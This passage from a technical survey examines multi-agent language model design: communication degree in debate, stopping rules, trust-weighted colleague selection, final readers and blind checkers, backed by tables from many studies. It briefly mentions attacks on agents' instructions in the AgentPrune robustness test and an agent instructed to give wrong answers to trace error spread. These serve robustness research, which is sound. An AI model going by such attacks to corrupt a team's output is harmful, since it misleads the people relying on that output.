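Keeping first answers independent does the most harm when the agents turn out to have different facts. In a hidden profile like those in HiddenBench, a vote on first answers would usually pick the wrong option, because the shared facts favour it. The agents should instead exchange their facts before anyone proposes an answer, so that each can then draw a conclusion alone from the complete set.

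## How many colleagues each agent should read

Once the team has saved its first answers, each agent can read some of them and revise its own. The number of colleagues an agent reads, called its degree, can range from zero to all of them. An agent that reads everyone sees every correct answer the team has produced, but also every mistake.

The number of readings depends on the number of rounds as well as on how many colleagues each agent reads, so a long debate with sparse sharing can require more readings than a short one in which everybody reads everybody. If n agents each read k colleagues per exchange, and the first of R rounds is for writing first answers, the team makes n × k × (R − 1) readings. Eight agents that each read two colleagues make 208 readings over 14 rounds, while eight agents with full sharing make 112 over three rounds.

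### Sparse debate and full sharing

In 2024, *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* compared four degrees in teams of six agents. Most of the random variation between runs comes from the first round, so the researchers generated one set of first answers and reused it for every degree. The table also gives the score of a majority vote without debate. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 for the first two sets of questions (simple algebra and school arithmetic) and on GPT-4o for MathVista, which combines mathematics with pictures.

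| Colleagues each agent reads | MATH (algebra) | GSM8K | MathVista | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, vote only | 60.0% | 80.0% | 53.0% | Not reported |
| 5 (full sharing) | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% | Baseline |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% | 9–15% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% | 20–29% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% | 33–44% |

Agents that read two colleagues did at least as well as agents that read all five, and they used far fewer tokens. But accuracy showed no clear pattern as the number of colleagues changed, and each column covers only 100 questions, so a single question shifts the score by one point. The token saving is much better established than any gain in accuracy. A larger test used 500 examples per task and had Mistral 7B agents judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. On both tasks, agents that read two colleagues scored about one point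 higher than agents that read all of them, and they used half as many input tokens.

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, also found that full sharing was more accurate than reading two randomly chosen colleagues. They ran six GPT-3.5 agents for up to three rounds of communication on 300 questions from each of three sets. Full sharing scored 1.5 points higher on arithmetic, 2.3 on logic and 1.7 on commonsense questions, but it used about three and a half times as many tokens. On arithmetic, accuracy with full sharing rose from 80.5% with four agents to 82.4% with eight, then fell to 81.8% with twelve, when each question took 58,400 tokens.

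Neither study included agents that revise their answers without reading anyone else's, but *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did. Ten copies of a small model answered over three rounds. In the last two, each agent received either the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine colleagues or only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents received colleagues' reasoning about unrelated questions, to check whether extra text alone makes a difference.

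| Questions and model | Reads nine colleagues | Reads unrelated reasoning | Revises alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

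Revising alone beat full sharing in all six rows, although Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance. The debates also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large and unusual numbers, unrelated reasoning lowered Ministral's score by 17 points and relevant reasoning lowered it by nearly 11 more, so most of the drop came from having any other text in the context.

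Bertalanič and Fortuna then reran the Qwen debates with two and four colleagues. On both sets of questions, agents did no better with any number of colleagues than they did revising alone. They still often adopted their colleagues' most common answer when they read only two colleagues. On GSM-Hard, they did so 69.4% of the time with two colleagues and 73.4% with nine. On MMLU-Hard, the figures were 77.2% and 85.5%. For small copies of one model, cutting from nine colleagues to two saves money, but removing the last two may matter more for accuracy.

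### How errors and correct answers spread

Whether reading more colleagues helps an agent can depend on the question. If the agent always adopts the majority answer among its own and those it reads, then, as in any majority vote, reading more colleagues makes it more accurate on questions the agents usually get right and less accurate on questions they usually get wrong.

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* found this pattern in real agents. The researchers showed an agent between two and five prepared solutions to each of three GSM8K questions and varied how many were right. Seeing more solutions helped when most were right, but sharply reduced the agent's chance of answering correctly when most were wrong. Sparse teams also took more rounds to become unanimous, and because agents rarely changed their minds after that, they had more rounds in which to correct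 a mistake.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how a single agent's answer spreads through a team. They took 500 exam questions that a team of six GPT-3.5 agents had answered correctly, instructed one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. For the opposite test, they took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and put the right answer into one agent's prompt. They repeated both tests on graphs ranging from full sharing to a chain in which each agent reads only the one before it.

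Their score for a graph averages the results over the agents:

(1/N) × Σ (1/√dᵢ) × Fᵢ.

Here N is the number of agents, dᵢ is the number of connections agent i has, and Fᵢ is 1 if changing that agent's output changed whether the team was right, and 0 otherwise.

The score for errors was up to 19% lower in the chain than with full sharing, so the chain contained mistakes better, but the score for correct answers was 10.5% higher with full sharing. The formula gives less weight to well-connected agents, so the raw difference in changed answers must be larger than these percentages. Accuracy on ordinary exam questions was highest at moderate densities, where some errors stopped spreading but most correct answers still spread.

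At least some of the apparent harm from a high degree may come from reading too early. In these graphs, agents take turns within a round, so "full sharing" means that each agent reads all the earlier agents before it writes. In all-to-all debate, agents answer alone before reading everyone. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o on six sets of questions, all-to-all debate averaged 87.5%, while Shen and colleagues' fully connected graph averaged 82.2%, although both designs let every agent read every other. The chain averaged 84.5% and a random graph 85.3%.

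### Learned graphs and random colleagues

If some connections help and others hurt, a designer could try to learn which ones to keep. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduces AgentPrune, an early method for doing this. It gives every possible connection a weight, samples graphs from those weights and runs the team on a few training questions. Connections that appear in successful runs gain weight. The training objective also favours graphs with a simple overall structure. AgentPrune then deletes the connections with the lowest weights all at once and uses the remaining graph for every later question, whereas an orchestrator can write new access lists for each one.

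AgentPrune cut the input tokens of two existing multi-agent systems by 28% to 73%, while accuracy changed by −0.9 to +2.8 points. It also made some teams harder to sabotage. When the researchers attacked an agent's instructions, a fully connected team scored 78.4% without pruning and 83.9% with it.

Much of this saving may not require any learning. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting 10% to 30% of the connections at random raised the accuracy of four GPT-3.5 agents by up to 2.8%. Shen and colleagues found that AgentPrune's graphs balanced the spread of errors and correct answers no better than random graphs of moderate density. However, AgentPrune scored about three points higher than the random graph in their GPT-4o comparison.

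In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison with random choice. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered alone in round 1. In each later round, every agent read two colleagues' latest answers and revised its own, and a majority vote decided the result. Agents read two colleagues under every rule, so the rules differed only in which two they read and when the debate stopped. The table shows averages over five sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions.

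| Which two colleagues | Rounds | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two neighbours (ring) | 14 | 76.27% | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbour, one changing distant agent | 14 | 77.07% | 57,520 |
| Two random colleagues, drawn again each round | 14 | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Rule switches with the level of disagreement | 14 | 76.53% | 57,320 |
| Graph learned in the style of AgentPrune | 14 | 76.27% | 57,590 |
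| Two random colleagues | 3 | 77.33% | 12,360 |

All the accuracies lie within about one point of each other, while the standard deviation between repeated runs on a single set of questions was as high as 5.3 points. The 0.6-point gap between the ring and random colleagues is therefore weak evidence about which is better. Even the same rule scored differently across runs. Stopping random selection at round 3 scored 43.3% on GPQA in one set of runs, but 48.7% when the researchers took the round-3 answers from separate 14-round debates.

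Random colleagues may still be preferable because they can spread answers faster. In a ring of eight, an agent's answer can influence five agents, including its author, after two exchanges, and all eight after four. With two random colleagues per agent, it can influence about six after two exchanges. Choosing colleagues at random also takes only a line of code and requires no training questions.

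The comparison is not entirely fair to AgentPrune. AgentPrune saves tokens by deleting connections, but Wang et al.'s adaptation had to keep two per agent, so it could improve only which colleagues each agent read. The study also didn't test full sharing or a vote on the first answers, so it can't show that reading two colleagues is better than reading seven, or that debating was worthwhile at all.

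### When to stop

Wang and colleagues found that stopping at round 3, after two exchanges, used 22% of the tokens of the full debate with no loss in average accuracy (last row of their table). Accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that extra rounds brought little benefit, and that accuracy on difficult mathematics problems fell slightly after the first few rounds.

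Wang and colleagues tried two rules that stop each debate when its answers settle. The first waits until the majority answer has stayed the same for two rounds in a row. The second also requires a low uncertainty score, which averages how widely the answers are spread and the share of agents that have just changed their answer, each measured from 0 to 1. The first rule scored 76.1% using 13,820 tokens, and the second scored 77.2% using 18,600. Neither can stop before round 3, because both require two unchanged rounds first, so neither can use fewer tokens than a fixed stop at round 3.

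Rules like these also measure agreement rather than correctness. Batra and colleagues found that debate makes unanimous wrong answers more common, and a rule that requires agreement will accept those answers as readily as correct ones.

Stopping at a fixed round doesn't suit every model. The researchers repeated the test with three other models on three sets of questions, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.0% to 91.3% when it stopped at round 3. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.7 to 4.0 points higher at round 3 than at round 14 on all three sets. Stopping early saved tokens with every model, but its effect on accuracy has to be checked each time.

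Running fewer rounds saves money that can go toward more agents. In *M3MAD-Bench*, raising the number of debating agents from two to six increased accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH and from 66.6% to 70.2% on MathVista. Each agent also read more colleagues in the larger teams, but the researchers attribute the gain to having more attempts, which makes it more likely that at least one agent finds the right approach. A designer can add attempts without having each agent read more colleagues.

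### When colleagues report test results

Agents searching for the cause of a fault can share test results, which are more solid than the opinions discussed so far. When an agent reliably reports that a setting is not to blame, every agent that reads the report can discard all the explanations involving that setting. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many colleagues each agent must hear from for this to keep a search under control.

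In their model, a candidate is a partial explanation, such as "setting A is on and setting C is 3". In every round, each surviving candidate branches into b longer ones, and each agent runs m tests and shares the results. Let q be the chance that one shared result rules out a given wrong candidate. If each agent hears from d colleagues, the number of wrong candidates is multiplied each round by roughly

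r = b × (1 − mq)^d.

Wrong candidates multiply when r is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. The critical communication degree is the number of colleagues, d, at which r averages 1 over the whole search. Suppose each candidate branches into two and each colleague's result removes one in eight wrong candidates. With five colleagues, r is 2 × (7/8)⁵ = 1.03, so the number of wrong candidates grows slowly. With six, r is 0.90, so the number falls.

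How much communication helps depends on how far a test result applies:

- If the agents are guessing a password, a wrong guess rules out nothing else. Reading colleagues only prevents repeated guesses, and the critical degree is zero.
- If each step must be finished before the next can begin, no amount of reading shortens the search.
- If the search narrows from a general area to a detail, a failed test rules out only candidates on the same branch. Agents spread over more and more branches, so deeper searches need a higher degree.
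- If the same assertion can appear in many different candidates, one failed test removes all of them. The critical degree is then about 2L ln b / (mT), where L is the number of possible assertions and T the number in a complete explanation.

In the last case, each agent should read fewer colleagues when explanations are longer, because a longer explanation contains more assertions that a test could refute. Zheng et al. used three tasks of this type: an artificial puzzle, a search for the combination of settings that makes an aircraft collision-avoidance program fail, and a search for the forces behind a moving object's path. The approximate formula gives about 5.5 colleagues for the first and third tasks and 10.6 for the second, compared with the paper's own predictions of 6.10 and 10.90.

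Simple programs that followed the model's rules came close to its predictions. In teams of 40 language model agents, each agent generally needed to read more colleagues than predicted. The table shows the estimated critical degree when code sent every test result to an agent's colleagues and when the agents decided what to send.

| Model | Puzzle: code / agents | Collision program: code / agents | Forces: code / agents |
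|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.10 | 10.90 | 6.10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.55 / 12.82 | 12.79 / 17.69 | 8.77 / 13.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.64 / 16.01 | 12.90 / 29.15 | 8.34 / 17.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.39 / 7.87 | 10.52 / 12.88 | 10.95 / 13.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.88 / 7.06 | 10.05 / 13.71 | 8.17 / 8.48 |

These estimates are rough because the researchers tested only degrees of 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39, on six versions of each task, and drew straight lines between the results. A figure such as 6.55 is therefore a point on the line between the results for no colleagues and for eight. The two values slightly below the theory are within the margin of error.

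The larger gaps arose because agents that chose what to send left out negative results, which are the ones that eliminate wrong candidates. Qwen3.5-9B reported only 36% of its negative results, compared with 84% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents needed more colleagues when their model reported less. Having code forward every result solves this without changing the graph.

More reasoning effort didn't lower the number of colleagues each agent needed to read, and usually raised it. With more reasoning, the GPT-6 Luna agents tended to settle on the same promising tests. The average number of different assertions they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the collision task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in the forces task. When colleagues report the same result, an agent must read more of them to learn as much as before. Each agent by itself was at least as likely to complete the search with more reasoning, but its results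 were less useful to its colleagues. Similarly, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer errors in Hanabi but shared most of those that remained. Assigning different tests to different agents would be a more direct remedy than having each agent read more colleagues.

### Choosing colleagues by trust

A team can try to pick the most reliable colleagues instead of drawing them at random. Gou and Liu's method, DySCo, scores every possible connection between a sender and a reader before each exchange. The score rises with the sender's trust weight, its stated confidence, how much its answer differs from the reader's, and how relevant its role is to the reader's task. The score falls with the length of the sender's message. Each reader then receives messages from its two highest-scoring colleagues.

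The trust weight changes after every round:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (ρV + (1 − ρ)A).

V is a checker's score for the agent's reasoning, A is how much the agent agrees with the majority, and λ and ρ set the balance. The checker can be a program that runs tests, or another language model.

Gou and Liu also tested a version that uses trust alone, to separate the effect of choosing colleagues from that of the method's other features. This version can be compared with choosing colleagues at random when both use the same amount of compute.

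| Who each agent reads | GSM8K | LogiQA | StrategyQA | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, vote of six | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 1,900–3,100 |
| Two fixed neighbours | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 3,600–4,800 |
| Two random colleagues | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 3,600–4,800 |
| Two most trusted colleagues | 81.8% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 3,600–4,800 |
| All five colleagues | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 12,400–16,200 |

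Choosing colleagues by trust scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than choosing them at random. The gain is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, but it appeared on all three sets. The complete method did better, with 84.3%, 78.5% and 85.4%. It also shortens messages, weights the final vote by trust and confidence, and stops early, so the choice of colleagues explains only part of its lead.

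All six agents were copies of GPT-3.5, and in the published algorithm each starts every question with equal trust, so trust can't guide the first exchange. Afterwards, it reflects the opinions of the checker and the majority. If the checker is weak, an agent with a correct minority answer loses trust for disagreeing, and fewer colleagues read it in the next round. Gou and Liu also warn that agents that happen to be right or sound confident early on could attract most of the attention, and they suggest occasionally adding random connections.

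Agents can better judge which colleagues to trust when those colleagues differ in lasting ways and the team keeps a record of their past performance. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models can pick out the most reliable of four colleagues from such a record. Most models did so more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. On the harder GPQA questions, the strongest models succeeded over 85% of the time and two small Qwen models 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The tests used adversarial settings, where unreliable colleagues may be easier to spot than in an ordinary team.

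*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) compared agents that started with no memory of their colleagues, a correct memory, or a memory with shuffled entries. The memory changed which colleagues the agents consulted, but the researchers detected no gain in accuracy.

When a team mixes models of known strength, the designer can skip the estimation. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* placed one GPT-3.5 agent among five weaker Mistral 7B agents, in a graph with one central agent connected to all the others. The team scored 67.0% with the stronger model in the centre and 65.8% with it at the edge, compared with 64.0% for a vote. The stronger model's answer reached every weaker agent in one exchange from the centre, instead of two from the edge.

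### Setting the degree and the number of rounds

For a team whose agents all have the same facts, the following procedure needs only a set of questions with known answers.

1. Save one set of first answers and reuse it for every rule. This removes most of the random variation. If two rules still give different results on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10/n), or 3.2 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 1,000.

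2. Let each agent read two random colleagues per exchange for about five rounds, and save every round's answers. A single run then gives the accuracy for every possible stopping point, including a vote on the first answers. Choose the earliest round that isn't clearly worse than the best one.

3. At that number of rounds, try degrees of zero, two, four and the whole team. The zero condition, in which agents revise alone, shows whether reading helps at all. In Gou and Liu's complete method, going from one colleague to two raised average accuracy by 1.3 points, and going from two to three added only 0.3 while using 32% more tokens.

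4. Look separately at easy and hard questions. If a higher degree helps on questions that most agents get right and hurts on the rest, the average hides the harm, and the gains are mostly on questions that a plain vote would have got right anyway.

5. If agents exchange test results that they can rely on, start with a higher degree, have code forward every result and give the agents different things to test. Verdicts are short, so hearing from ten colleagues may cost less than reading two full solutions.

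6. Try trust weights or a learned graph only after this, and compare them with random colleagues at the same degree and number of rounds. Count the training questions and the checker's calls as part of their cost.

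## What the final reader and the checker should see

When the agents have finished answering and revising, the team has several outputs and needs one. Ordinary code can count the answers, a final reader can combine them, or a checker agent can accept or reject them one at a time. All three methods can start from the same saved outputs, so a designer can change the last step without rerunning the earlier steps.

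### When the right answer is in the minority

Suppose the train in the earlier example crosses into a time zone one hour ahead, so it arrives at 13:15 local time. Five agents answer alone. Three leave out the time difference and write 12:15, and two write 13:15.

A vote returns 12:15. A final reader can see that two of the five solutions mention the time difference, so it doesn't have to think of the time zone itself. But it also sees that the other three agree and that each adds correctly, and it may treat their agreement as evidence. In the sparse-debate experiment, agents that read mostly wrong solutions to arithmetic questions were much less likely to answer correctly.

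A blind checker gets the question and one candidate answer, such as "12:15", without the working or the other answers, so the majority can't sway it. But it has to work out the arrival time alone. If it also forgets the time difference, it will accept 12:15 and reject 13:15.

| Arrangement | What it reads | What it can detect | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Answers only | A mistake that few agents make | A mistake that most agents make |
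| Final reader | All candidates with their reasoning | A step or fact that only some candidates include | Agreement among wrong candidates, fluent but wrong reasoning |
| Blind checker | The question and one candidate | An answer that conflicts with its own working | Its own mistakes and beliefs |

The team also needs a rule for using the checker's verdicts. Suppose the checker examines each different answer once. Code returns the answer it accepts, and falls back on the vote if it accepts both or neither. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the two verdicts are independent, the team recovers 13:15 with probability

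t × (1 − f).

With t at 90% and f at 30%, that chance is 63%, while a vote alone would always fail here. If the majority had the right answer, the team would lose it only when the checker rejected it and accepted the wrong one, which happens 3% of the time.

### Teams with and without an orchestrator that checks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which first appeared in December 2025, compared teams in which no agent checks the others' outputs with teams in which the agents or an orchestrator read them. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. The nine main models range from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All architectures had the same tools and matched reasoning-token budgets.

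| Architecture | Agents | Who reads the agents' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | No other agent |
| Independent | 3 | Nobody; the system joins the outputs without a vote |
| Centralised | 3 and an orchestrator | The orchestrator, over up to five rounds |
| Decentralised | 3 | Every other agent, over three rounds of debate |
| Hybrid | Several and an orchestrator | The orchestrator and some of the other agents |

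The study's best-known figures are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The first version defined the factor as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. Neither figure can be that ratio, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and a team that always failed would score only 1.9. The average success rates give ratios of about 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. In the current version, 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working records, and task failure is a separate measure. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the factor by itself didn't significantly predict success.

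Two other figures concern factual errors, which the researchers identified with a separate checking method for each kind of task. If E is the factual error rate, the reduction is

(E for a single agent − E for the team) / E for a single agent.

Independent teams had an error rate 4.6% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent's, while teams that checked outputs had a rate 22.7% lower. If a single agent's error rate were 20%, the teams' rates would be about 20.9% and 15.5%. The 22.7% is an average over centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an orchestrator. A breakdown by type of error separates the architectures.

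| Error | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Omissions fell most, which makes sense if the orchestrator can notice that one report lacks something another contains. But reducing these errors didn't always lead to success on the task.

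| Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six sets, but they clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately. In Minecraft, each action changes the materials available for the next, and checking could not make up for the harm done by splitting the work.

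The independent teams never voted, so these results don't show that an orchestrator is better than a vote. The orchestrator also divided up the work, so its reading of the outputs wasn't the only difference between the two setups.

A smaller test on web research compared teams with a strong orchestrator and weak agents to teams with a weak orchestrator and strong agents. The teams with strong agents did slightly better with models from all three companies: 21% against 19% for OpenAI, 42% against 37% for Anthropic and 23% against 18% for Google. With 100 questions, each gap is a few answers, and switching between the two arrangements changes three agents but only one orchestrator. Still, a strong orchestrator can't make up for reports that lack the needed evidence.

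### Mixture-of-Agents and the cost of reading weak candidates

In Mixture-of-Agents, a method from 2024, several models answer the same question, and another model reads all their answers and writes a new one. The method can stack layers of agents, with each agent reading every output of the previous layer. Nielsen and colleagues compared their Conductor with a version that had one layer of seven agents and one final reader. This version made eight calls per question, with outputs capped at 4,096 tokens and internal reasoning kept to a minimum.

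The seven agents were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3, a DeepSeek model, and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Mixture-of-Agents scored 38.57%, while GPT-5 alone scored 57.50%. The next table shows this result with those for mathematics (MATH500), exam questions (MMLU) and general reasoning (RLPR). Its last column gives the best agent's lead over the second best.

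| Questions | Average of the seven agents | Mixture-of-Agents | Best agent alone | Best agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 72.7% | 83.1% | 85.3% | 2.4 points |
| MMLU | 83.9% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.9 points |
| RLPR | 31.1% | 38.4% | 39.6% | 5.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.2% | 38.6% | 57.5% | 17.4 points |

Nielsen and colleagues examined the logs and found that the final reader made poor use of weaker models' programs and was often misled by wrong ones. They report that the method did better where the models were closer in ability. Closeness among the best models seems to be what matters, since Gemma 3 was far behind on all four sets. On the first three, a reader that followed the second-best agent instead of the best lost little. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was probably often in a minority, and the reader had to recognise GPT-5's program among seven. Programs are also harder to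 compare than multiple-choice answers, because two correct programs can look completely different.

The comparison with GPT-5 overstates the harm from reading, because Nielsen and colleagues chose the final reader at random. A randomly chosen agent that ignored the candidates and wrote its own program would score 32.2% on average. Reading the candidates seems to have helped the typical reader by about six points, though returning GPT-5's program would have scored far higher. To measure the harm to a strong reader, a designer would have to make GPT-5 the final reader and compare its answers with and without the other candidates.

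A vote among copies of one strong model did better on MMLU than Mixture-of-Agents and used fewer tokens. With five samples each, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.0%, 91.3% and 91.6%, using 1,376 to 1,658 tokens per question. Mixture-of-Agents used 11,203 tokens on average over the four sets. The vote and the final reader worked from different candidates, so these results don't show which would combine the same answers better.

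A final reader can also spoil a correct candidate by rewriting it. In several tasks from BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-5 ignored strict formatting rules when it was the last agent. The Conductor succeeded when it gave that role to a smaller Qwen or DeepSeek model. A vote or a checker that returns a candidate unchanged avoids this problem.

### Hiding the author's reasoning

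*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether checkers do better without seeing the reasoning behind an answer. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from each of four sets, and ten models judged whether its answers were right. Each judge saw the question and the answer, with or without Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

The table covers six of the judges on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which 23.2% of the answers were right. Its last column applies the rule from the train example to the measured rates, again assuming independent verdicts. The first figure in each cell is for judges that saw only the answer, and the second is for judges that also read the reasoning.

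| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Chance of recovering a right minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 42% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 39% → 24% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 61% → 37% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 62% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 50% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 65% → 52% |

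The three weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-8B named the wrong person as the girl in a Green Day video. Its reasoning first put the song on the wrong album, but the rest followed smoothly from that mistake.

DeepSeek and Claude became stricter, catching more wrong answers but also rejecting more right ones. Whether that helps depends on what happens after a rejection. If the team can try again, Claude should see the reasoning, because 69% of the answers it accepted with the reasoning were right, compared with 49% without it. If code has to choose between two existing candidates, Claude does better without the reasoning. The figures in the last column are probably too high for real teams, because questions that mislead most of the agents are likely to mislead the checker too.

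Well-written reasoning could mislead even strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more of the wrong ones after reading its reasoning. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false facts had a larger effect. The judges were therefore responding both to how smoothly the reasoning read and to whether it was true.

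A checker's accuracy can be misleading, as the results for GSM8K show. Reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were right, and the judge accepted almost every answer once it had read the reasoning. Of the 30 wrong answers, it accepted 12 without the reasoning and 26 with it.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) proposes a better measure, the verifier gain, which is the expected improvement in accuracy from keeping only the answers a checker accepts. By that measure, Qwen3-8B's gain on GSM8K fell from 2.8 points to 0.7 when it read the reasoning. The study also found smaller gains when the checker and the author came from the same model family, because checkers tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove this bias, so it helps to choose a checker from a different family. Gains were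 also larger on logic and mathematics than on questions that rely on recalling facts.

The case for showing the reasoning is strongest when the checker's job is to find a faulty step. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), checkers read another model's reasoning about whether a statement follows from clinical information. They were right 98% to 100% of the time on questions about causes, but only 20% to 60% on questions that required combining several conditions. The checkers were often right more than 70% of the time even where the models that wrote the reasoning were right less than half the time. However, a checker that rejected everything would also be right more than half the time on those questions.

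### Reviewing in a fresh session

A checker that starts in a new context doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, even if it runs on the same model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how this affects reviews by giving Claude Opus 4.6 different amounts of background on 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported problems that were planted errors.

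| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The full conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear (p = 0.004). Reviewers that saw only the work beat those that saw the full conversation by 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Their lead over reviewers that also saw the request falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

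Song initially reported clear advantages over all three alternatives, based on the first of three runs. The reviewers that saw only the work scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Song later excluded one run of the full-conversation reviews because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have made all three differences significant.

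A fresh review works better than a repeated one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another experiment by Song in which a second round of review lowered performance and produced 62% more false alarms. A second reviewer should therefore start without seeing the first one's comments, just as agents should write their first answers alone.

### Hiding opinions but showing evidence

Hiding the source material is much more harmful than hiding the author's reasoning. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for errors in answers that were supposed to follow a given source. It found 60.7% of the marked errors without the source and 92.3% with it, and false alarms fell from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer. When given the wrong source, the judge flagged more text in general, so it found 76.1% of the errors but raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer.

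The same study found that a judge without evidence can do worse when it sees the question. On 1,000 items from HaluEval, a set of right and wrong answers, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and treat that as correct. When the judge had the relevant facts, it flagged only 15% of correct answers. In the train example, the checker should receive the timetable and the time zones along with the proposed arrival time.

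*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a team of agents in which each checker gets one claim, the evidence for it and any requirement the final product must meet. The developers don't show the checker the author's full record, so that it doesn't adopt the author's assumptions. They also don't usually ask it to solve the whole problem again, because a second full solution can introduce new errors. They give no test results for this choice. A narrow check also depends on someone choosing the right claim. For example, a checker that only confirms that 9:40 plus 2 hours 35 minutes is 12:15 won't find the missing hour.

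*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, uses two reviewers. The first checks single steps that the main agent considers pivotal, and the second reads the whole record, including the problem, every entry and the proposed answer. Both have their own instructions and computing tools, so they can redo a calculation without relying on the main agent's. If the first reviewer rejects an entry, the main agent has to correct it and redo everything that depended on it. The second reviewer can catch a mistake in a step that the main agent did not submit for checking, but it also reads all the reasoning that may have misled the main agent.

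## How much of a colleague's record to pass on

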